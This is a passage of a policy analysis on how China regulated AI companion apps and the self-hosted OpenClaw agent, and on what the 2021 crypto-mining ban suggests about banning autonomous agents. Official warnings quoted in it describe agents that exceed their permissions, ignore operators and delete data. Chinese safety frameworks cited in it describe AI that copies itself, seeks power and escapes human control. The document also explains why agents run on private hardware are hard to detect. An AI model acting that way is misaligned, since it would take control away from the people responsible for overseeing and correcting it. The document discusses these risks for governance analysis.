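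Regulators could try the same approach with autonomous agents by imposing expensive, loosely worded requirements on any app whose agent acts without approval, making app stores check compliance, and waiting for the large companies to remove the feature. Companies would probably resist more than they did over companions, because customers pay for agents that get work done. Ma and Zhang quote analysts who expect rapid growth in that market, and government policy promotes it. ByteDance might respond as it did in July, by moving the autonomous functions to a separate app with fewer users and stricter identity checks. Autonomous agents would then be less common but still available.

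### Protest and displacement

The removals caused grief among users. Yan Yongqi, a 19-year-old student in Shanxi, told Bloomberg that she had exchanged 280,000 messages with her virtual boyfriend and spent days crying at home. Others had modelled their characters on dead relatives or former partners. A 15-year-old in Shanghai said she saw her companion as family (Siu, Osawa and Yang, 2026, *Crackdown on AI Lovers Ignites Heartbreak in China*). The law now bars apps from offering a virtual relative or partner to someone her age, a restriction that doesn't apply to adults.

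Users complained online, uninstalled the apps and urged one another to call the companies and the authorities, as Fu (2026) reports in *‘I still miss him’*. Some suspected that the government wanted women to give up virtual boyfriends and have children. Opinion was divided on the social network Weibo, where some users saw the closures as a sensible business decision.

Much of the anger was directed at the companies. Critics asked why they hadn't checked users' identities or charged for the feature instead of closing it, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features*. This was convenient for the CAC, which had not prohibited companions for adults and so could leave the companies to explain why they had withdrawn them.

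Other chatbot services reported an influx of users from Doubao and Qwen and began to require identity checks, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). Officials may have been content with that, because it moved companions into apps that check users' identities. Xingye alone had close to 150 million users in September 2025. Its owner, MiniMax, built it after removing an earlier companion app, Glow, from several app stores in April 2023 because of pornographic content. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang told Fu she doubted that the new rules would do much to derail the companion business, since companies were working on alternatives.

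Moving a particular character was harder. The Next Web's *Doubao's AI companions are gone* reports that neither Doubao nor Qwen gave users a way to transfer one. Doubao and Maoxiang don't share servers, so users had to save their chats and rebuild the character in the new app. One woman whose character imitated her former boyfriend moved her data to Maoxiang and then paid for another copy on a different platform, but told Sixth Tone that it never felt the same. Another user, 24-year-old Evangeline Qi, extracted her companion's stored memories with help from a technically skilled friend so she could recreate him elsewhere.

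The three companies could end these relationships on a date they chose because the characters ran on their servers. Users kept only what they had copied. But a persona agent consists largely of a written description and a chat history, and anyone who has saved both can give them to an open-weight model on a home computer. The replacement may speak differently, but no company can withdraw it. The companion rules don't apply to it either, as long as its owner doesn't offer it to the public.

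### Since August

Sixth Tone reported on 2 September that the character feature was still closed in Doubao despite the protests. The woman with the copy of her former boyfriend said she would gladly pay if it reopened. No outlet appears to have reported since then that the characters have returned to Doubao, Qwen or Yuanbao, with or without the safeguards that the rules require. The deadline for saving Doubao's records passed on 15 October.

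New companions can still get through the filing system. The filings of September and October include one humanlike companion, so at least one provider thought compliance was worth the effort.

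## The response to OpenClaw, an agent people run themselves

OpenClaw is an autonomous agent that tens of thousands of people in China installed for themselves in early 2026, so no Chinese company could switch it off as Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had switched off their companion characters. State employers reportedly told staff to keep it off office computers. Everyone else got safety advice, and some local governments offered money to people who built on it.

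### What OpenClaw is

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw on the code-sharing site GitHub in November 2025 and has since joined OpenAI. *'Raise a lobster'* (Gordon, 2026) describes it as a harness for a model that the user chooses separately. It supplies instructions for breaking a goal into smaller tasks, connections to tools such as email and calendars, and a memory. Chinese users call it the lobster, after its logo.

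China Briefing's *China Agentic AI OpenClaw Boom* (2026) explains how OpenClaw works. The program runs on the user's machine and sends her request to a model, usually over the internet. The model picks a first step, and OpenClaw carries it out, for example by opening a browser or changing a file. OpenClaw then sends the result back to the model, which picks the next step. This process can continue while the user is offline, and she can send OpenClaw instructions through WeChat or Telegram. OpenClaw reaches at least the fourth level of autonomy on Mitchell and colleagues' scale, and the fifth whenever it writes and runs its own code.

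Nobody in China has to file OpenClaw itself. Steinberger published it as code rather than offering it as a service, and the 2023 Measures don't apply to someone who runs it only for her own errands. If she connects it to a Chinese model, that model will normally have been filed, but the filing doesn't cover the software on her laptop that lets the model act. A shopkeeper who uses OpenClaw to answer customers is a harder case, since he arguably does offer a service to the public.

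### How fast it spread

On one Friday in March 2026, nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have its engineers install OpenClaw. Freelancers charged 500 yuan (about 70 dollars) for a home visit. One Beijing programmer's installation business took 7,000 orders within weeks and grew to more than 100 employees, according to *China's platform economy is an AI deployment engine*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The shopping site Tmall reported a 40 percent rise in computer sales that month as people bought separate machines for their agents.

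The two available counts of installations in China differ widely. CFR reports that the security company SecurityScorecard found 85,000 active instances there in mid-March, compared with 48,900 in the United States. A centre under the police ministry counted only about 23,000 in China, out of more than 200,000 worldwide, in a warning that Huanqiu republished as *极易成为网络攻击重点目标*. The two organisations presumably defined an active installation differently. Both probably scanned the internet, which would miss many agents behind ordinary home routers, so the true number could be well above either figure.

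The police centre could count so many because OpenClaw was badly secured. By default, it accepted connections from any address and required no password. The centre said 85 percent of installations were exposed to the internet and named the regions where they were concentrated, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong. The authorities could therefore find a careless user fairly easily.

### Notices to state employers

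Bloomberg reported on 11 March that government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* carries the full report. Several had to report existing installations to their superiors for security checks and possible removal. Some employees also could not install OpenClaw on personal phones that they used on the company's network. Other notices only required approval before use.

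All of this rests on people whom Bloomberg did not name. The industry ministry and the agency that supervises state enterprises did not immediately answer its questions. Many other outlets repeated the story, but most were relaying Bloomberg, so they add little evidence. The basic claim is still believable, because several people described the notices and the details vary as one would expect if each employer wrote its own. Just one person said the ban extended to the families of military personnel, the only detail that would clearly take the restrictions beyond the workplace.

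The headlines were stronger than the reporting. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* has "bans" in its headline, but its text describes warnings. It also mentions the central bank's call on 11 March for "proactive yet prudent, safe and orderly" management of AI in finance, which was about AI generally and isn't evidence of a separate measure against OpenClaw.

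An employer can decide what staff install on its computers without a new law. The Chinese state employs a great many people, so this power reaches further in China than it would in most countries. But a bank clerk who obeyed the notice could still run OpenClaw at home on her own laptop and connection.

### Safety advice for everyone else

The public warnings are much better documented. The industry ministry's vulnerability database issued one in early February, before the craze peaked, according to The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns*. On 10 March the national emergency response team called OpenClaw's default settings "extremely fragile" (China Daily, 2026). Trivium China's *Beijing throws cold water on the OpenClaw frenzy* (2026) notes that this team sits under the CAC, so the internet regulator was involved from early on, but through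 its security engineers rather than the filing system.

On 11 March the vulnerability database followed with "six dos and six don'ts", Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) reports. The full Chinese text, in Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!*, comes close to describing how autonomy could be limited in practice. It advises users to give the agent only the permissions its task requires, to keep detailed logging on, and to require a second confirmation or human approval before the agent deletes files, sends data or changes system settings. For financial trading, it recommends human review and an emergency cut-off in case the agent starts placing orders out of control.

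In March, the database named several decisions that a person should approve. The Agent Opinions, two months later, left open which decisions should require approval. The database's list was only advice, and a user who ignores it faces no penalty unless this leads to something the law already punishes.

The emergency response team and an industry association added guidelines on 22 March for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers. Cui (2026), in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*, reports that the guidelines advise individuals to use a dedicated device or an isolated virtual machine, avoid administrator rights and keep sensitive personal data away from the agent. This setup advice strongly suggests that officials did not intend to stop private use.

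A stricter risk notice for industrial firms, republished by Huanqiu, says they should in principle not give OpenClaw system-level permissions, because it might ignore an operator's legitimate commands and damage equipment or halt a production line.

Officials were mostly concerned about outside attackers. The police centre reported that 336 of 3,016 add-ons in OpenClaw's public marketplace contained malicious code, and it listed 82 recently disclosed vulnerabilities, 12 of them critical. It also warned that an agent might exceed its permissions, disregard its user and delete data even without an attacker. Advocates of a ban would recognise that danger, but the proposed remedy was better configuration.

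### Subsidies and domestic versions

While the warnings were going out, local governments were competing for OpenClaw developers. The amounts vary between reports:

| Place | Offer | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Longgang district, Shenzhen | Up to 10 million yuan for "one-person companies" | Gordon |
| Longgang district, Shenzhen | Up to 2 million yuan for OpenClaw applications, in a draft open for comment | Tom's Hardware |
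| Wuxi | Up to 5 million yuan for uses in robotics and industry | Gordon |

The two Longgang figures probably describe different parts of one package. The Online Citizen also lists free housing and rent-free offices among the districts' proposals. The offers were maximums, some were still drafts, and none of the reports mentions an actual payment. They still show that in March a district government saw no order from Beijing that would make advertising such a scheme risky.

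Chinese companies moved just as quickly. Gordon reports that by mid-March the cloud businesses of Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu had all adopted OpenClaw or a spinoff. Tencent released its own version, WorkBuddy, and the AI developers MiniMax and Moonshot released MaxClaw and Kimi Claw. People queued at Baidu's Beijing headquarters to have OpenClaw installed on their laptops. The emergency response team noted in its alert that all the major domestic cloud platforms offered one-click deployment.

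Kalyani (2026) writes in *Raising a Lobster* that ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu replaced the foreign model with state-approved Chinese ones and kept the data in China. A hosted version also has a provider, which matters more to a regulator. Officials can summon that company, make it register the product and tell it to add an approval step. They can't do any of this with a program that a user downloaded from GitHub.

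The provider can also close the service. Tencent stopped accepting new users of QClaw, its consumer version, on 24 September and will shut it down on 24 December 2026, according to TechNode's *Tencent’s QClaw to stop operating on December 24* (2026). Tencent cited business adjustments and is moving users to WorkBuddy, so the closure does not indicate that it is retreating from agents. Users can download their configurations and the agents' memories until March 2027.

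### No ban and no filing by users, so far

As of early December 2026, the authorities had not announced a nationwide ban on OpenClaw or required the people who run it to file anything. Instead, the summer campaign against AI misuse targeted accounts, websites, apps and the agents they hosted, and the November phone notice places duties on manufacturers, app stores and developers.

Filing for agents is now official policy, however. The party's cyberspace commission recently issued a national informatisation plan for the next five years that calls for improving the "assessment and filing" of agents, on-device models and humanlike services. 赵精武 (2026) quotes the passage in *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务*, a Legal Daily column on how to divide security duties for agents. The passage does not specify who would file. Every earlier filing duty has fallen on providers, so this one probably will too. In that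 case, a company selling an agent would have to file, but a person running OpenClaw for herself would not.

赵精武 argues in the column that the security of agents isn't a private matter for companies or users, because an agent can search for vulnerabilities and write phishing emails continuously while the defenders still rely on human labour. A legislator could use that reasoning to justify imposing duties on the person who runs the agent, though the plan, as quoted, does not impose them.

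### Could officials have stopped it?

OpenClaw use declined in China, but government action explains little of the decline. Capelouto (2026), in *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China*, attributes it mainly to the difficulty of using OpenClaw and the cost of model calls, and reports that by September the United States had more installations than China. Huxiu's *OpenClaw 2.0发布难阻用户流失，龙虾之父困于浪潮* (2026) shows that the decline was worldwide. Weekly downloads from npm, a site that distributes software packages, peaked at over 1.5 million in mid-March, then fell back to their level before the craze. Huxiu points to rival agents, cheaper office products from large companies and Anthropic's decision to stop customers from using their Claude subscriptions with OpenClaw. Costs doubled for those who switched to paying per call.

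Security worries may have contributed. In March, sellers on Alibaba's resale site Xianyu were already charging about 299 yuan to remove OpenClaw. Some customers had presumably read the official warnings, but others may just have tired of it.

Anthropic's decision is a clue to what a government could do. A model supplier that recognises OpenClaw's traffic can make the agent expensive to use or block it, and most OpenClaw users depended on models run by someone else. China's model suppliers need the CAC's goodwill for their next filing. If the CAC had told them in March to refuse OpenClaw, most users would have lost access to Chinese models. There is no report that the CAC asked them to do this.

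The authorities left other options unused as well:

| Where they could have acted | What they did publicly in 2026 | Would it stop someone with a model on her own hardware? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese cloud platforms | Issued safety guidance | No |
| Chinese model suppliers | Gave no order to refuse OpenClaw | No |
| Download sites | Gave no order to remove it | Only if she had no copy yet |
| Exposed installations | Counted them and warned users | Only if hers was visible from the internet |
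| Apps that the agent uses | Let developers refuse agents on phones | Partly, if the app recognised the agent |

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China told Bloomberg in March that adoption was outpacing the regulators, who usually respond to new technologies with extraordinary speed. That may explain why they did little in the first weeks, but it can't explain the following eight months, when three agencies wrote a national policy promoting agents and nobody announced a rule against running one privately. The state could have made an agent nearly useless to an ordinary user with a cloud account and a Chinese model, but it did not try to stop such users.

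Relay services offer some evidence of what happens when people try to get around a ban. American AI companies bar users in China, but *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security firm Team Cymru found more than 80,000 servers that get around these bans. Most of the servers the firm first confirmed ran one of two free programs from GitHub. They were spread over 457 networks, none of which hosted more than about 11 percent of them. Chinese officials dislike the relays too. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the state security ministry warned developers in June about leaks and illicit trade in data. The internet office in Jiangsu also warned one relay company.

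So free software that many people host can survive when well-funded companies oppose it and a government disapproves of it. But the comparison has limits. Some of the relays are outside China, where its police can't seize them, and Beijing hasn't announced a campaign to eliminate them. Relays also need customers, which should make them easier to find than a private agent.

### Open-weight models on private hardware

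Somebody who runs both the agent and the model at home is much harder for officials to stop or detect than the typical OpenClaw user. No model supplier can refuse her requests, and no cloud host can inspect her files. If she closes the port that OpenClaw leaves open by default, a scan probably won't find her. Officials could still learn about her agent from its activity, such as odd payments or an attack on another computer, or from somebody who reports her. To find an agent that only sorts email, they would more or less have to search the machine.

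Few people seem to have worked this way in the spring, and cost is an obvious reason. CFR estimates that a model processes five to thirty times as much text for an agent's task as for a chat, which can mean millions of tokens (the small units in which models handle text). People who run a downloaded model must supply the computing power themselves. A home computer can run small models, but these are generally worse at long tasks. But OpenClaw has become easier to set up. Version 2.0, released on 31 August, works almost immediately after installation and supports local models.

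The events of 2026 are therefore weak evidence of whether China could suppress such agents, because there are no reports that it tried. Given the practical obstacles, it could probably keep them rare by removing the software from Chinese sites and punishing the installers, but it probably could not eliminate them.

The state has more control over models that developers have yet to release. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published draft export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including language models and agents. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax have since completed a registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. Putting a model's parameters on a public website makes them available overseas, so export rules can apply to the release itself. The draft would license open-source releases automatically.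 If the ministries later refused to license models that were especially good at acting alone, Chinese developers could no longer lawfully publish new ones.

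## What China's ban on cryptocurrency mining achieved

The closest Chinese precedent for a ban on autonomous agents is the 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining, another computing activity that both companies and individuals carry out. Miners' computers make enormous numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle, and the first miner to solve it earns new coins. The authorities closed most large mines within months, but some miners continued in secret, and in mid-2026 China still had about an eighth of the world's Bitcoin mining.

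### How Beijing imposed it

The state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), had already considered a ban in 2019. It put mining on a draft list of industries to phase out that April but left it off the final version in November. At the time, some local governments were attracting mines with tax breaks and cheap electricity.

The national crackdown began with a brief mention in the summary of a State Council financial stability committee meeting, which Vice-Premier Liu He chaired on 21 May 2021. The summary, gov.cn's *Vice-premier calls on preventing financial risks* (2021), lists combating Bitcoin mining and trading among many financial tasks, with no deadline or penalty. A source in Fortune's *What helped spur China's crypto crackdown?* (2021), a Bloomberg report, said officials had concluded that Bitcoin mining was increasing demand for coal and encouraging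 dangerous illegal coal extraction.

Provinces acted on this signal without waiting for a rule. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (2021) reports that Inner Mongolia had already opened a platform for public tip-offs, and that within days of the meeting it proposed tough penalties for companies involved in mining. China Banking News notes that mines also shut down in Xinjiang and Sichuan.

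The written national ban came four months after the meeting, on 24 September, when the NDRC published a notice it had issued with ten other central bodies. According to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021), the notice prohibited new mining projects and barred power companies from supplying miners. It also made the ban on new projects a criterion for judging how well local governments saved energy, so officials who tolerated a new mine risked a worse assessment.

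Existing mines got time to close but had to pay a surcharge of at least 0.30 yuan per kilowatt-hour until they did. Hainan set the surcharge at 0.80 yuan, and Sichuan, where businesses normally paid less than 1 yuan for power, set it at 2 yuan.

The notice was only a policy document, and the NDRC strengthened it by adding cryptocurrency mining to its catalogue of industries to be eliminated. It approved the change in December 2021 and announced it in January 2022. Under State Council provisions from 2005, nobody may invest in such an industry, and banks must stop lending to it. Mining is still in the 2024 edition, according to the Shaanxi Development and Reform Commission's official copy of the list, *产业结构调整指导目录（2024年本）淘汰类清单*.

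The agencies banned a whole activity without a new statute by adding it to a list that already had State Council backing. They could try the same with autonomous agents. Software would be an unusual addition to a catalogue of obsolete equipment such as furnaces and looms, but so was cryptocurrency mining.

The ban was weaker against individuals. The notice did not make mining a crime, but courts have refused to enforce mining contracts. In one case that the Supreme People's Court publicised, a county court in Sichuan voided the sale of three mining machines for 62,000 yuan and made the parties return the machines and the money. Refusing to enforce contracts could deter a company that sells AI agents to other companies, but it wouldn't affect a programmer who downloads an agent for free.

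### How officials found miners

Several authorities shared the search for miners. According to a January 2022 report in Science and Technology Daily, market regulators checked business registrations, power companies watched for abnormal consumption, telecoms regulators looked for mining traffic, and banks looked for unusual movements of money. The People's Bank of China's *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency Trading* also required the CAC to work with the central bank on better technical tools for tracking mining.

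Authorities could find large mines by their electricity use. Inner Mongolia closed 45 mining projects in the first nine months of 2021, which in theory would save 6.58 billion kilowatt-hours a year. That equals an average demand of nearly 17 megawatts per project, too much for a grid company to overlook. Some miners avoided the grid by buying directly from small hydropower stations. Yunnan's energy bureau said in December 2021 that it had ended all such illegal supply in the province.

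Network traffic revealed much smaller operations. Most miners join a pool, which divides the guessing among its members and shares the reward, so their machines stay in contact with the pool's servers. In October 2021, Jiangsu's telecoms regulator reported 4,502 internet addresses involved in mining, which together used 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day. That averages about 2.4 kilowatts per address, less than many single mining machines use.

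It is harder to tell from traffic whether a machine's owner knows about the mining. In November 2021, Peking University (2021) told its departments that higher authorities had detected mining on some of the university's computers. The university investigated and found that malware was doing the mining in most cases. It ordered every department to check its own systems within days.

That month, the NDRC also put more pressure on provinces to investigate state-owned companies and considered charging higher power prices to those that kept mining, according to Bloomberg's *China Warns State Firms on Crypto Mining, Mulls Punitive Steps*.

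Some miners pretended to be cloud-computing companies or data centres. In June 2022, Shanghai's industry commission ordered data-centre operators to inspect their sites, including their customers' activities, and to sign a pledge not to take part in mining. Operators that broke the pledge faced higher power prices and penalties under the city's credit system.

### How much mining the ban stopped

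The ban appeared to have almost ended mining in China only in July and August 2021. Mathis (2021), in *U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world's #1 Bitcoin miner*, reported in October that the crackdown had "effectively eliminated" mining there, drawing on data from a Cambridge University research centre that showed China's share falling to almost nothing in those two months. *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022), which covers the following months, shows China back in second place by September 2021.

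Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining-services company Luxor, publishes more recent estimates each quarter in its *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Hashrate Index 2025; Philpot 2026). Another data firm, CryptoQuant, gave a higher estimate in Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (November 2025).

| Date | China's share of Bitcoin mining | Source |
|---|---|---|
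| April 2021 | 46% | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| July and August 2021 | Near zero | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance |
| October 2025 | 14.1% | Hashrate Index |
| November 2025 | 15–20% | CryptoQuant, in Reuters |
| January 2026 | 11.7% | Philpot |
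| June 2026 | 12.2% | Philpot |

The Cambridge figures for China in the summer of 2021 are probably far too low. The centre relied on a few pools to report where their members connected from, so a miner using a virtual private network could appear to be in another country. The data placed 3 percent of the world's mining in Germany, although the centre knew of no meaningful mining there. The centre thought it unlikely that Chinese miners had rebuilt so much capacity within a month. Many had probably kept mining throughout, hiding behind foreign connections at first and switching to faster and so more profitable Chinese ones once they felt safer.

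There is better evidence that the ban shut down many machines. Researchers can estimate the Bitcoin network's total computing power without knowing where the machines are. The centre's figures for the United States imply that the total averaged about 149 exahashes per second in January 2021 (an exahash is a billion billion guesses). By 27 June it had fallen to 57. Mining in the United States was growing during those months, so most of the loss was probably in China.

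By December, total mining worldwide had almost fully recovered, because much of the industry had moved out of China rather than shut down. The ban still served the government's aim of saving coal at home. A similar ban would be less useful against autonomous agents, because an agent on a server in Kazakhstan can still send emails to China or break into computers there.

The ban caused only part of the decline in China's share. Chinese miners once had over 75 percent of the network's computing power, but Miller, in *The Bitcoin Mining Backlash; Dogecoin’s Unhappy Inventor*, notes that the Cambridge data showed them already leaving before the restrictions of May and June 2021.

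The later figures are also uncertain. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) explains that the service combines pool data with data on the trade in mining machines and the use of particular firmware. Its estimates therefore depend less on internet addresses, but the service still has to guess how much mining people are hiding. The estimates also aren't strictly comparable with Cambridge's, so the fall from 21 to 14 percent between 2022 and 2025 may partly reflect the change of method.

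Miners told Reuters they went where electricity was cheap. One in Xinjiang, who gave only his last name, Wang, started in late 2024 and said new projects were under construction. Xinjiang produces more power than it can send to other provinces, and some local governments had built more data centres than they could fill. Mining machines also remained on sale in China, where Canaan, a large manufacturer, earned 30.3 percent of its revenue in 2024, up from 2.8 percent in 2022. Canaan says making and selling the machines there is legal.

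The authorities have kept up some pressure on miners. Philpot reports that about 400,000 machines in Xinjiang went offline in December 2025, and that China's estimated mining power fell from 145 to 125 exahashes per second. By June 2026 it had fallen to 115. Philpot attributes the decline over the year to enforcement in Xinjiang, though low Bitcoin prices were also driving miners out of business in most countries.

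China's remaining miners have about three quarters of the computing power that the entire world's network had in January 2021, largely because machines have improved. Liu Honglin, the founder of a Chinese law firm, told Reuters that the authorities "cannot stop such activities completely" and predicted that they would gradually relax the policy.

### Mines, training clusters and laptops

Training a large AI model resembles mining in some ways, but running a small agent hardly does:

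| | Mining | Training a large model | Running a small agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Heavy and constant | Heavy for weeks or months | Similar to other uses of a home computer |
| Hardware | Machines built for mining | Thousands of AI chips with many other uses | An ordinary computer |
| Outside traffic | Regular contact with a pool | Little needed during training | Resembles browsing or chatbot use |
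| Easily mistaken for | A data centre | Running existing models | Everyday office work |

The NDRC's notice defined mining as the use of "special mining machines" to produce virtual currencies, according to China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021). This was an unusually simple target, because an inspector who found a room full of these machines could be fairly sure what they were for.

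Officials could find a large training cluster through its power use, as they found the mines in Inner Mongolia. But they would have trouble telling from outside what the chips were doing, because a data centre that trains a new model looks much like one that runs a chatbot. Mines and AI data centres can also use the same sites. Philpot reports that listed mining companies worldwide have announced more than 70 billion dollars in contracts for AI and similar computing, and some are replacing their mining machines with AI chips. To enforce a ban on training, officials would have to inspect the work itself or track the chips, as Aguirre proposes.

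A ban on training would also be a poorly targeted way to stop autonomous agents. It would prevent companies from developing better chatbots and translation tools as well as better agents, and it would do nothing about open-weight models already published.

Power companies could not help find a small agent. A laptop typically uses less than a tenth of a kilowatt, a small fraction of the average use at the mining addresses in Jiangsu. A desktop computer running its own model uses more, but so does one running a video game, so power use would not distinguish them.

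Network traffic could help regulators find an autonomous agent only if the agent relies on a model in a data centre. The model's supplier is then in a similar position to a mining pool, because all its customers connect to the same known servers. But a telecoms regulator would see only encrypted traffic to a company that also runs chatbots, so the supplier would have to identify the agents. An agent whose model runs on a home computer needs no supplier, whereas a miner has to communicate with the Bitcoin network to get paid.

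Miners earn more with more machines, so the most profitable operations are also the easiest to notice. But an agent can be useful to its owner on a single laptop, so a ban that shut down every large installation could leave most private users unaffected.

### Would a register have helped?

China had no filing system for miners when the crackdown began, so officials had to compile lists from tip-offs, power records and inspections. Yet the network's computing power reached its low just over five weeks after Liu He's meeting. A register could hardly have closed the big mines much faster, since the power companies already knew where large amounts of electricity were going.

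The CAC's register would be more useful in a ban on agents than in a ban on mining, because software leaves no trail comparable to mining's. The authorities could use it to contact thousands of companies on the first day, but they would still have to work out which filed products were autonomous agents.

Companies could also disguise their products, as miners did when they called their sites data centres. The maker of an autonomous agent might describe it as an office assistant and leave some of its tools out of the description.

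The register would be least useful against people who use autonomous AI privately, because they have nothing to file. The mining ban was also weakest against private operators, but officials in 2021 could at least look for them by their electricity use and their connections to mining pools.

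## Whether Beijing wants such a ban

China's crackdown on Bitcoin mining began with a brief mention in the summary of a meeting chaired by a vice-premier. A ban on autonomous AI could begin the same way, but only if the leadership wanted one. Chinese leaders often say that AI must stay under human control, but they also subsidize the spread of AI agents through the economy, and no senior official appears to have proposed banning them.

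### The Party's interest in staying in charge

The physicist Max Tegmark argues that the Communist Party would stop uncontrollable AI to protect itself. Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in advanced AI development. Newsio's *China's AI balancing act*, a copy of a late-2024 CNBC report, presents his argument that the Party's first concern is to keep control, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outsmart humans, would take that control away. On this view, China would have a reason not to build AGI even if the United States didn't exist.

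Tegmark also expects American leaders to act in their own interest. Each government would first stop its own companies from building AI that nobody can control. Both would then want to stop everyone else, including North Korea, and push the rest of the world into a moratorium. Neither would have to trust the other at the start. Tegmark's *The AGI Entente Delusion* argues that the rival "entente" strategy, which some of its followers privately call "crush China", is harmful to American security.

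Hardly anyone disputes that the Party wants to stay in power. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that the minister of state security named a threat to the political regime among six main risks from AI. But the wish to stay in power would lead Chinese leaders to ban autonomous AI only if they also believe they couldn't control it. If they think they could, the same wish is a reason to build it.

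Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China told CNBC that she wouldn't count on China to limit its AI out of fear for Party rule. She said similar predictions about the internet had all proved false. She expects China to try to dominate AGI while restricting what the technology may do at home. The filing system seems to support her view, since the Party has used it to let companies build chatbots while making them censor the answers.

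Even if Tegmark is right, his argument covers only AI powerful enough to threaten the state. An agent that buys train tickets without asking its user first is no danger to the Party, so this argument gives Beijing no reason to ban it.

### Musk's meeting with officials

Tegmark supports his view with a story he heard from Elon Musk. In early 2023, Musk reportedly told Chinese officials at a high-level meeting that if anyone built AGI, the superintelligence, rather than the Party, would control China. Tegmark says that the officials reacted strongly, that some had never considered the idea, and that China issued its first AI regulations less than a month later.

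The last part is wrong. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, dates the algorithm register to 2022 in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. The deep-synthesis rules took effect in January 2023. Musk and Tegmark may have meant the first rules specifically on generative AI, but the dates are still awkward:

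| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2022 | Recommendation rules take effect |
| 10 January 2023 | Deep-synthesis rules take effect |
| 11 April 2023 | CAC publishes its draft on generative AI |
| 23 May 2023 | CAC adopts the final text |
| 30 May 2023 | Musk arrives in Beijing for publicly reported meetings with ministers |
| July 2023 | The agencies publish the 2023 Measures |

If the conversation took place on that trip, the draft had already been public for seven weeks and the CAC had adopted the final version. The Measures came out more than a month after the meeting. An earlier, unreported meeting in March would fit Tegmark's timing, but officials would have had to write the draft very quickly.

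The content of the rules is stronger evidence against the idea that alarm about superintelligence motivated them. The draft was mostly about truthful and politically acceptable output, and its trigger, the capacity to sway opinion or mobilise people, dated from 2018. The agencies then loosened the text and exempted research, which officials alarmed by superintelligence would be very unlikely to do, because the exemption covers the laboratories most likely to build it.

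The account of Musk's warning reached CNBC second-hand, and neither the Chinese foreign ministry nor Tesla had commented when CNBC published it. Musk may well have given the warning, and the officials may have been startled, but the account is weak evidence of what Chinese officials thought in 2023. It is also no evidence that their fear of AGI led to the rules.

### What officials say about losing control

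Official texts are better evidence. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, traces the warnings to a safety framework that experts wrote under the CAC's guidance in 2024. Later statements repeat and extend them, including Xi Jinping's remarks in Washington, reported in The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

| Date | Speaker or document | Statement | Source |
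|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | First safety framework | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control | The Straits Times |
| September 2025 | Second framework | A sudden leap in intelligence could precede this; "preventing loss of control" becomes a principle | The Straits Times |
| July 2026 | Xi, in Shanghai | AI should always remain under human control | The Straits Times |
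| August 2026 | Sun Xiaobo, foreign ministry | China is speeding up research on broader AI legislation | The Straits Times |
| September 2026 | Third framework | Addresses autonomous agents and AI that improves itself | The News International |
| 24 September 2026 | Xi, at the White House | China and the United States have the ability and the duty to keep AI under human control | The Business Times |

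These warnings are more than a reply to American ones, since the first framework came out two years before the American debate of September 2026. An expert commentary on the CAC's website described a possible "AI breaking loose" that could threaten human survival. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the third edition also warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend. Some people in the Chinese system evidently take the danger seriously and can get warnings about it into official documents.

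However, "under human control" can mean that a person approves each important action, which would rule out a fully autonomous agent. It can also mean only that somebody is able to stop the system, which would allow an agent to run unsupervised for weeks. Xi hasn't publicly explained which he means.

The rest of his Shanghai speech favours the looser meaning. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) puts innovation and open-source sharing first and control second. People who run agents at home depend on open-source software and open-weight models, so a ban that reached them would conflict with Xi's first point. According to *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026), Xi also asked how humans could get along with thinking machines and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions. In both questions, he seems to assume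 that such machines will exist.

Officials also worry about other countries' AI. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI could endanger China's critical infrastructure and called for stronger AI security. This worry gives security officials a reason to want equally capable Chinese models for defence.

The newsletter Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider American loss-of-control scenarios unrealistic because an agent never has unlimited resources or permissions. They argue that humans can restrict its computing power, its credit and the systems it can enter, and can shut it down. The newsletter describes the prevailing approach as "deploy first, govern along the way", and CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) finds that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as governable.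 Neither source includes a survey, so it's hard to know how widely officials share this view.

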